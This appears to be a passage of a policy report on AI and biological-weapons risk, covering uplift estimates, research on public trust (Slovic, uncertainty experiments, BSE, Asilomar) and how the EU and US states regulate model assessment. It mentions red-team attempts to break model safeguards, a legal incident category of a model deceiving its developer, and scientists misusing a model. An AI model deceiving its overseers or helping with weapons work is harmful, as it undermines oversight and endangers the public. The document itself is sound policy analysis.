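The reply starts with severity. Righetti's central estimate is that an epidemic of this kind would kill about 2.5 million people. By his figures, the full AI scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of roughly $100 billion at the value US agencies place on a life. The estimate of deaths per epidemic is sensitive to very rare, very large epidemics. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Even the lower figures would justify a good deal of spending to prevent a risk of 1 percent a year, but not much if the risk were one in a million, so the argument also depends on how likely such an epidemic is.

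The rarity of intent to make biological weapons is also less reassuring if more people become able to make them. In Righetti's scenario, the number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only sevenfold because he assumes that the newly capable are less likely to try than trained biologists. But he also assumes that some people would become interested once the task looked easier.

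AI can create so many capable people only if it can coach practical work. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the 2025 survey, said in the article carried by Wish Pittsburgh that troubleshooting had long been a bottleneck for terrorist groups, and that the expertise could now reach "many, many more people". Zhang, Knight and colleagues, who ran the trial of computer tasks, similarly argue that a general-purpose model can now supply expertise whose scarcity used to be a natural barrier. Their evidence supports this claim for computer tasks, but the claim is still a prediction for laboratory work.

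A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks argues that AI can already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent one unlike anything in nature. Among the bacteriophages that the Stanford team designed with AI, only those at least 92 percent identical to a known virus worked, and making them took a lot of skilled manual labour. The researcher therefore expects the danger to resemble familiar ones, and would focus on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses and on controlling the supply chain, especially synthetic DNA.

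This fits the evidence better than either extreme and agrees with Righetti's baseline, in which trained biologists account for most of the risk. Its weakest part is the suggestion that safeguards on frontier models would do little because specialised tools matter more. Agents based on frontier models are becoming able to run those tools, so the two can't be treated as fully separate.

### What would change people's minds

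A laboratory trial with current models would be the most useful new evidence, and the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its forecasters how they would respond to one. If 25 percent of novices with AI completed the core tasks and only 5 percent of those without it did, their median estimate of the epidemic risk would rise to 0.7 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 percent. The forecasters expect much lower success rates. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial is 7 percent with 2026 models and 11 percent with 2030 models.

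Peppin and colleagues want evidence about the whole chain of steps, gathered with proper comparison groups under realistic conditions, rather than a single trial of separate tasks. A trial in which novices used AI to carry a harmless project from plan to finished product, obtaining their own materials, would provide much of that evidence. A confirmed case in which AI supplied a skill that a real attacker lacked should also persuade a sceptic, as should good evidence that more people are trying to make biological weapons.

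Worried people should become less concerned if several trials found that new models gave participants little help, particularly participants with some scientific training, or if independent tests showed that DNA suppliers' screening reliably caught dangerous AI-designed sequences. Those who hold the middle view would have to reconsider if AI-designed viruses that differ greatly from any natural virus began to work, or if automated laboratories removed the need for skilled workers. The War on the Rocks article predicts that such laboratories will become more common in the 2030s.

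Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project by itself. This is reassuring, but it has very little bearing on most of these estimates, which concern people who use AI.

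## Whether accurate assessment earns public trust

The AI Safety Fund's second reason for making models safe was that doing so would build public trust. No published experiment appears to have tested this claim for AI and biology. The relevant evidence comes mostly from other subjects, including nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food, unemployment figures, tornado warnings and beef.

### Trust and trustworthiness

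The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that more trust is the wrong aim. In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), she argues that trust is well placed only in matters where the other party is reliable, competent and honest. A person or organisation with those qualities is trustworthy, even if nobody trusts them. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she uses the investors whose savings Bernard Madoff stole as an example of people who trusted too much.

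The sensible aim in biosecurity is therefore warranted trust, which means trusting only the developers that deserve it. Suppose six of ten developers test their models honestly and well. If the public trusts all ten, it is wrong about four. If it trusts only five of the six good ones, it is wrong about one, and distrusting a good developer is unlikely to lead to deaths. Polls would show more trust in the first case, and the industry might well prefer it.

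Trust also depends on the task. Someone might reasonably trust Anthropic to report its models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test but not to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

People have to judge all this from incomplete evidence, and some of those they are judging will try to mislead them. The BBC essay *A Point of View* points out that the untrustworthy may withhold evidence, distort it, or hide it behind glossy publicity. A long safety report is therefore poor evidence that a company is honest. Readers need claims they can check themselves, or that have been checked by someone they have reason to believe.

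### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic published the best-known evidence on this in 1993. He and his colleagues asked 103 college students to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community. The students rated how much each of 45 news events would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news, such as officials lying to the government, had a much larger effect than good news, such as a year without reported safety problems. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle.

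The only piece of good news that raised trust substantially was that the plant had set up an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to close the plant.

The study is limited because the students were reacting to invented events, and the good and bad events were not equally important. A lie to the government matters more than one uneventful year. But Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about GM food, so the pattern isn't limited to American students or nuclear power.

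Some of the asymmetry is simply good reasoning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a competent operator has a serious failure in one year out of 100 and an incompetent one in ten years out of 100. A failure multiplies the odds that the operator is incompetent by ten ($0.10/0.01$). A year without one divides those odds by only 1.1 ($0.99/0.90$). The number of clean years needed to cancel out one failure is

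$$n = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.1} \approx 24$$

A public that took two decades to forgive such a failure would be behaving quite sensibly.

In two surveys about the nuclear power industry and the food supply, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (*New Information and Social Trust*, 2002) found that people's reactions to news depended on their initial trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. An AI company that people already distrust may therefore gain very little from an accurate report, while one they like may keep their trust for some time despite a poor one.

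### Surveys about AI

Pollsters have rarely asked the public about biological weapons made with AI, and the available question also covers other dangers. In September 2025, Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 US adults online whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" by developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons or by blackmailing users. According to *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, 63 percent said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure. Someone worried only about blackmail would have said yes, as would someone who thought an attack possible but extremely unlikely. The examples in the question may also have prompted people to say yes.

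A Morning Consult poll for another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, has a similar problem. MacKenzie reports in *Poll* that 76 percent of more than 2,000 registered US voters thought foreign actors were likely to use AI to harm the United States. That harm could be a biological attack, but it could equally be propaganda or hacking.

More is known about trust in the people in charge of AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Pew also asked about 1,000 AI experts, and more than half of them gave the same answers. The public's distrust can't come mainly from ignorance of the technology if people who work on it feel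 much the same way.

Testing by independent experts is more popular than testing by companies or government. Gallup surveyed just over 3,000 US adults in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, and 72 percent said independent experts should conduct safety tests of AI systems. In the same survey, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Such support is easy to express in a survey, though, because respondents don't have to say who counts as independent or who should pay.

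Several newer polls are about AI itself. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 US adult citizens, conducted between 31 March and 2 April, 47 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 45 percent trusted it not much or not at all. Only 23 percent trusted it to make ethical decisions, and 64 percent did not. Quinnipiac University (2026) also found low trust in a national poll of US adults in March 2026. In that poll, 55 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026).

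These answers are not a rejection of AI. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 percent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

O'Neill doubts that surveys of this kind measure trust well. She told Times Higher Education (*Onora O'Neill*) that the supposed crisis of trust may be mostly "what we tell inquisitive pollsters", since people who say they distrust hospital consultants still want their operations. There is a similar pattern with AI tools, which 51 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll said they had used to research topics they were curious about. But use isn't proof of trust either, because people may use a tool they distrust if it is convenient or their employer requires it.

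Attitude surveys also can't show whether the distrust is deserved, or whether better information would reduce it. Nearly all the figures here come from the United States, and people in countries with a different history of regulation might answer differently.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Researchers have run experiments on whether people trust a number less if its source admits that it might be wrong. The answer matters for biological risk because almost every honest estimate has a wide margin of error.

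van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the plain estimate, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The sentence clearly lowered trust, but the difference made by the range was not statistically significant.

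The researchers then combined the results of their four online experiments. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Effect of admitting uncertainty | With a numerical range | With an explicit sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

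If answers follow a bell-shaped curve, an effect of size $d$ can be turned into the chance that a random person who saw only the estimate trusts it more than a random person who also saw the uncertainty:

$$\Pr = \Phi\left(\frac{|d|}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With no effect, the chance is 50 percent. For trust in the number, it is about 54 percent with a range and 65 percent with a sentence. The cost of giving a range is therefore real but very small.

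In October 2019, for the fifth experiment, the BBC News website showed readers different versions of a live article about unemployment. Of the 1,531 people who answered questions afterwards, those who saw a range noticed the uncertainty, but they trusted the number and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Prior opinions made little difference to how people reacted to uncertainty. In an experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less overall but reacted to the stated uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

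Later work is broadly consistent with this. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people in several countries. Giving a numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

A small loss of trust in a number isn't necessarily bad, because people should rely less on a number that is uncertain. A regulator should want people to keep trusting the source, and giving a range seems to reduce that trust very little.

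Van der Bles and colleagues also tested ranges half and twice as wide. Readers did not see the number as more uncertain when the range was wider, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. A reader might therefore treat the 200-fold disagreement among the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters much like the gap between 3.7 and 4.1 percent unemployment. Whoever publishes such a range needs to say that it is extremely wide and explain what would narrow it.

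These experiments also measured trust straight after reading, but the benefits of candour should appear later, when a confident claim turns out to be wrong. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, Anne Marthe van der Bles said that reporting uncertain estimates as absolutes may produce "negative sentiment if people end up feeling misled". Eleonore Batteux and colleagues tested this idea in a British trial, published in 2022, in which some people read a confident announcement about COVID-19 vaccines and others read one that admitted uncertainty. When both groups later read less encouraging news about the vaccines, trust fell more among those who had read the confident announcement.

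### False alarms

Assessors who are candid about uncertainty must still decide when to raise an alarm. A good warning system for a severe danger will produce many false alarms by design. If acting on a warning costs $C$ and would avert a loss of $L$ when the danger is real, a warning is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger, $p$, exceeds $C/L$. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, the threshold is 5 percent, and 19 out of 20 warnings issued at that threshold will be false.

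But if each false alarm makes people less likely to act next time, it has a further cost, $T$. The condition becomes

$$p > \frac{C+T}{L+T}$$

If $T$ is also 1, the threshold rises from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent. How cautious a warner should be therefore depends partly on how large $T$ is in practice, and the evidence is mixed.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 that missed places officials had ordered evacuated. They found, by contrast, that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people planned to leave. Residents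 seemed to accept that a hurricane can change course.

The two findings are compatible if people forgive a false alarm when they can see that the danger was real and understand why it missed them. If so, warnings about biological misuse are at a disadvantage. People learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, but years without a biological attack wouldn't show whether a warning about a model had been right. If people acted on the warning, they also wouldn't know whether an attack would have happened otherwise.

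AI developers have already had something like a false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had fairly described the delay as partly an experiment in responsible release. But many people remember only that a company once called a weak model too dangerous to publish, and they bring it up when a developer issues a new warning.

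### British beef

British vets identified BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. The government asked a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood to assess the danger. In 1989 it reported that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. For years afterwards, ministers and officials repeated the reassuring part. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

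On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. More than 170 people in Britain have since died of the human form of the disease.

The public inquiry, led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied. Officials sincerely believed that the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry nevertheless judged the campaign of reassurance a mistake, and found that the public felt betrayed when the news changed. The Independent reported its conclusion that an advisory committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" for fear of alarming people, and that this had happened repeatedly.

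*BSE in the UK*, an analysis of the government's communication, traces part of the problem to the Southwood report. The working party did not explain its reasoning clearly or discuss the uncertainties openly, so officials could easily read its conclusion as firmer than it was. When advisers later changed their view of the risk, nobody clearly told the public. Officials kept quiet to prevent an overreaction, which made their eventual statements less believable.

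This case is more useful than a simple cover-up would be because the officials were sincere. In 1989 "most unlikely" may have been a defensible reading of the evidence. The officials lost trust mainly because they treated a provisional judgement as settled, and then had to reverse it after people had eaten the beef. No one can know whether candour would have worked better, since an honest statement in 1989 might have ruined many farmers and caused a panic, though the panic would have been about a real danger.

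The same choice arises whenever somebody reports an uplift trial. After Active Site's inconclusive result, a developer could announce that chatbots don't help novices make viruses, or it could say that the trial, which tested mid-2025 models, was too small to show whether they do. The second statement will still be true if next year's trial finds a large effect.

The government created the Food Standards Agency partly to restore trust. After the inquiry, the new agency promised never to withhold vital information on food risks, and said that "when there is uncertainty and risk, we say so", according to Just Food. *BSE in the UK* credits the agency with a real commitment to openness but finds that it was not fully transparent about BSE.

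### Asilomar

American biologists faced the opposite temptation in the 1970s, when they had reason to fear their own work. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or other hazards. Leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether and how to resume. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed history. Donald Fredrickson became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later in 1975, so he was close to the events but hardly neutral.

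Participants at the meeting agreed that work should continue with safeguards matched to the risk, and only four or five people voted against the final statement. An NIH committee adopted it the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Scientists had placed a real burden on themselves, and the first press coverage was respectful.

The public had no part in the decision. Journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. On the third day, participants received an open letter from the group Science for the People, which working geneticists had helped write. The group argued that the decisions "must not be made without public participation" and that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field on their own. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, said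 the final statement was written "only to the cognoscenti in the field".

Angry disputes followed within two years. The argument in Cambridge, Massachusetts, spread to other cities, and New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill that the governor vetoed in 1977 after scientists lobbied him, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Senator Edward Kennedy's plan for a national commission to regulate biology also failed. Fredrickson says it took five years to repair most of the damage.

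The most encouraging evidence comes from Cambridge itself. The city council paused some of the research and asked a board of local residents to examine it. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the work with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal ones, and the council agreed. Residents who had time, access to experts and real authority reached a conclusion most scientists could accept.

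The biologists at Asilomar had probably overestimated the danger. By 1977, experts had largely dismissed the fear that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria could become a serious hazard, and the NIH relaxed its rules from late 1978. Their overcaution seems to have done less harm to trust than the British government's reassurance did. One likely reason is that much of the burden of the scientists' warning fell on their own research. It also helped that experiments could settle the question within a few years.

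People still disagree about what made the Asilomar meeting work. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four non-scientists who took part recalls that the consensus at an anniversary meeting 25 years later was that the original had succeeded only because its organisers kept to questions of safety. Critics fault the meeting for that narrow focus. A critique carried by the Center for Genetics and Society concedes that scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence, but people can acquiesce in a decision without trusting those who made it.

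### The position of AI companies

AI developers are open to both kinds of mistake, and they have a commercial motive in each direction.

Overstating a danger can look like marketing, because a company that warns of its model's frightening abilities also advertises them. Some readers dismissed Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse by scientists for this reason. A statement is good evidence of honesty only if a dishonest company would be less likely to make it. A dishonest company would readily say "Our model is extremely powerful, and we have made it safe", because both claims make the company look good. Blocking most of biology in Fable 5 annoyed paying customers, so it is better evidence that Anthropic believed its own warning, though it doesn't show that the warning was correct.

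Companies are tempted to understate a danger because doing so keeps customers and regulators calm, but events or leaks may expose the understatement. For example, the public learned from a newspaper that GPT-5's risk rating had been lowered. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, but people who hear about such a decision from a leak tend to assume the worst. A company is in a much stronger position later if it publishes its staff's doubts when it makes the decision.

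When an AI company assesses its own product, it usually chooses the tests, sets the threshold, interprets the borderline results and decides what to publish. It can do all of this honestly, but a careless company can publish the same reassuring report, so the report does little to help outsiders tell the two apart. This is the main argument for laws that require outside audits.

Companies could also make their behaviour easier to check by committing to it in advance. In 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, held a workshop in Paris for about 25 experts. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports strong support there for "if-then" rules, which tie a measurable danger threshold to a response agreed beforehand. People who know no virology can't judge whether a test was well designed, but they can see whether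 a company kept its commitment when a model reached the threshold. The benefit disappears if the company rewrites the rule once a model gets close. Anthropic's practice of treating new models as dangerous by default avoids some of this difficulty, because a wrong guess is then more likely to lose the company business than to endanger the public.

The workshop experts also called for clear risk communication suited to its audience. Most current documents are closer to Handler's description of the Asilomar statement. A system card with hundreds of figures is useful to a specialist but does very little to help a city councillor or a family doctor decide whom to believe.

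### Values, power and conduct

Some researchers think that accuracy has little to do with trust. George Cvetkovich and Timothy Earle argued in the 1990s that people trust those who seem to share their values. Most people can't check a virologist's work, so they consider whether the virologist cares about the same things they do. In experiments published in 2006, Earle and Michael Siegrist distinguished this kind of trust from confidence, which is based on past performance. They found that on morally important issues, people's view of an organisation's morality affected how they judged its performance.

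The surveys fit this account fairly well, since much of the public's unease concerns matters that no biosecurity test could settle. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area, and 41 percent of employed people were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. People who think AI companies are taking their livelihood may not care how carefully those companies test their models for virology skills.

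Trust also depends on whether the public has power. In Slovic's study, the only good news that clearly raised trust was that local people had the authority to close the plant. O'Neill makes a related point when she says she trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it has made itself vulnerable to her by taking them back without asking questions. AI companies publish a good deal about their models but have given the public almost no such power. When scientists held a new Asilomar meeting in 2025, civil society groups and academics objected on the same grounds, questioning the democratic legitimacy of any policy it might propose, according to a news item that appears with the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*.

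This objection is largely right about how people come to trust. An accurate assessment will do little to earn trust for a company whose conduct people dislike. But the objection is much less convincing about whom people should trust. Madoff found many of his victims in his own social and religious circles, among people who felt he was one of them. Shared values show at most that someone means well, and the BSE officials probably did mean well. To protect people from a dangerous model, a developer also has to know what the model can do.

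Accurate assessment is therefore necessary but not sufficient for warranted trust. It also affects conduct, because a company can't keep a promise to respond to danger that it hasn't measured properly. But it can't persuade people who can't check it and have no say in what follows.

Giving outsiders a say is harder here than it was in Cambridge, where residents could hear all the evidence. A citizens' panel on AI and biological weapons couldn't safely see the most worrying results. It might instead choose its own experts to read the confidential material and report whether the company's account was fair. The panel's members would still have to trust the experts, but they would have chosen them and could dismiss them.

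## How laws and regulators use the evidence

A regulator can demand confidential results that a citizens' panel could see only if a company agreed to show them. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws requiring developers to assess whether their models could help people build biological weapons, though two of the state laws had not yet taken effect. The laws differ mainly in who checks the assessment and whether a bad result stops a release.

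| Regime | Evidence required | Who produces it | Who checks it | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Full risk assessment before release, with tests of the model and its safeguards | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office | The developer must hold the model back until it judges the risk acceptable, and the AI Office can order changes or impose fines |
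| California (SB 53) | Published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The developer | The state attorney general, who can act on violations | Whatever the developer's framework prescribes |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same as California | The developer | State authorities | Much the same as California |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Much the same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The developer and its auditor | The auditor and state officials | Much the same, though an auditor may expose a broken commitment |
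| US federal policy | No general duty to test models | Developers, by choice | Government testers, where developers cooperate | Nothing automatic |

### The European Union

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. These companies must address several risks of large-scale harm, including biological incidents, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties began in 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order corrections. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

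Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers biology in some detail. A developer must test its model with up-to-date methods, which may include question sets, attempts to break the safeguards, and uplift trials with people. Testers must try to get as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could. The developer then estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, adds a safety margin for errors in the assessment, and compares the result with risk levels it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not release the model.

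These rules address many of the weaknesses in earlier tests, such as poor prompting and safeguards that nobody had tried to break. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice. But the developer still sets the risk levels, chooses the margin and decides what is acceptable.

Outside evaluators limit that discretion. The code requires them unless the new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Participants in Active Site's laboratory trial worked for about twice that long, so a developer that waits until a model is finished to start testing couldn't complete a comparable trial in the suggested minimum.

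Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, and X has signed only the safety chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed any of it. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show its compliance another way.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and says one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and says developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names.

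By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk gives no indication that the questions concerned biology. He also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

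The complaint is fair, though the AI Office already has the legal power to run its own tests. It may lack the staff to do so. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office has since gained a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts. They will help, but part-time advice cannot replace a permanent team of testers who know virology.

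### The American states

California's law, SB 53, grew out of a stronger and broader safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom also asked a group of experts for recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model can create such a risk by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments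 and say how far outsiders were involved.

The law doesn't count information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. This resembles the comparison with the internet in an uplift trial and is sensible in principle, but it could be hard to apply to the help that matters most. A model that diagnoses a failed experiment may use only published facts, but no website would have put them together for that user. A court might have to decide whether the diagnosis is "substantially similar" to the published information.

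In its findings for SB 53, the legislature said it expected the law to increase public trust. Research on trust suggests that publishing reports won't achieve much if readers can't check them. The law partly addresses this by banning developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The ban should therefore deter lying, but it would do little to prevent the kind of sincere overconfidence that damaged trust in British beef.

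Its rules on incidents also leave a gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its developer. None seems to cover the case of the scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed in 2026, since nobody was hurt. Officials who want warning of biological misuse would need to hear about such cases before an attack. The EU's code comes closer to covering them, because it requires developers to reconsider their assessments after near misses as well as serious incidents.

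Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects in general terms that "mere transparency is insufficient". A company could publish an honest report on a dangerous model and still release the model if its own framework allowed it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as similar in scope and substance. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the April 2026 Mondaq article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

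Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit them every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). No other state requires this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to verification. Legislators of both parties backed the bill, which passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These votes are consistent with polls showing strong support for independent testing.

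A compliance audit can establish only whether a company ran the biological tests it promised, used the threshold it published and applied the safeguards its results required. A company could pass even if its threshold was too high. Audits will be most useful if auditors also comment on whether the tests could have detected the danger.

Developers are unlikely to make a separate model for Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice. If so, the Illinois audits could also give people in other states better evidence, at least where auditors can publish their findings.

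### Federal policy on models and DNA orders

No general federal law in the United States requires developers to test a model for biological risk before release. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* finds that American safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary. The United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models in advance, auditing developers or stopping a release. CAISI, the federal centre that helped to test Anthropic's classifiers, does useful work with companies that cooperate, but a bad test result doesn't by itself prevent a company from releasing its model.

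Federal rules on DNA orders are firmer but cover only part of the market. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework for screening orders and customers. It was to apply through research funding, so scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health would have to buy only from suppliers that followed it. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. His AI Action Plan, published that July, proposed stronger biosecurity measures but doesn't bind private companies.

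This leaves a gap where screening matters most, because a private buyer may not have passed any checks, while a scientist with a federal grant has already passed a university's. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 would make screening compulsory for the suppliers it covers, with audits, penalties and checks on customers. The Belfer Center reports that the bill stalled in committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, so a new version may have a better chance.

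The case for compulsory screening is stronger than the case for most rules about AI models, because the evidence for screening doesn't depend on knowing exactly how much AI helps people make biological weapons.

### Promises that companies make

Before these laws, developers' own safety frameworks were the main constraint on them. These frameworks contain "if-then" promises, which people can act on without first agreeing on the total risk. Experts at RAND's Paris workshop favoured this kind of promise.

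A company can also withdraw its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, published by Semafor that month, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is reasonable. If several companies have equally capable models, a pause by one of them prevents little misuse and may give a less careful rival more influence. But a promise to pause is useful only if developers keep it when pausing puts them at a disadvantage, and losing ground to competitors is the most predictable disadvantage. The argument about rivals is a better case for a rule that binds every developer than for letting each one decide.

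California's law gives these promises some legal force without fixing their content. A large developer must follow its published framework and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification. It can therefore lawfully weaken a commitment as long as it does so openly. The EU's code is stricter because a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable, and a competitor's progress would be a weak reason to conclude that.

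In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed another set of promises, a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An accord like this could spread good habits before Congress acts, but it is not regulation, because a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment rather than a fine.

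Anthropic also promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. The news agency ANI reported both commitments in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Working inside the company would be a real improvement on reading a finished system card, because an evaluator could watch a biological assessment being carried out, see results that the company decided not to publish, and raise an objection before a release date made it awkward.

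The terms on which companies invite in outside evaluators matter, because evaluators who rely on a company for desks, data and future invitations may become reluctant to criticise it. The EU's code already contains some suitable protections. Signatories may not retaliate against qualifying outside evaluators for publishing findings, and their disclosure rules may not delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because the details would increase the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI could apply the same rules to the evaluators they invite in.

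### Public bodies in Britain

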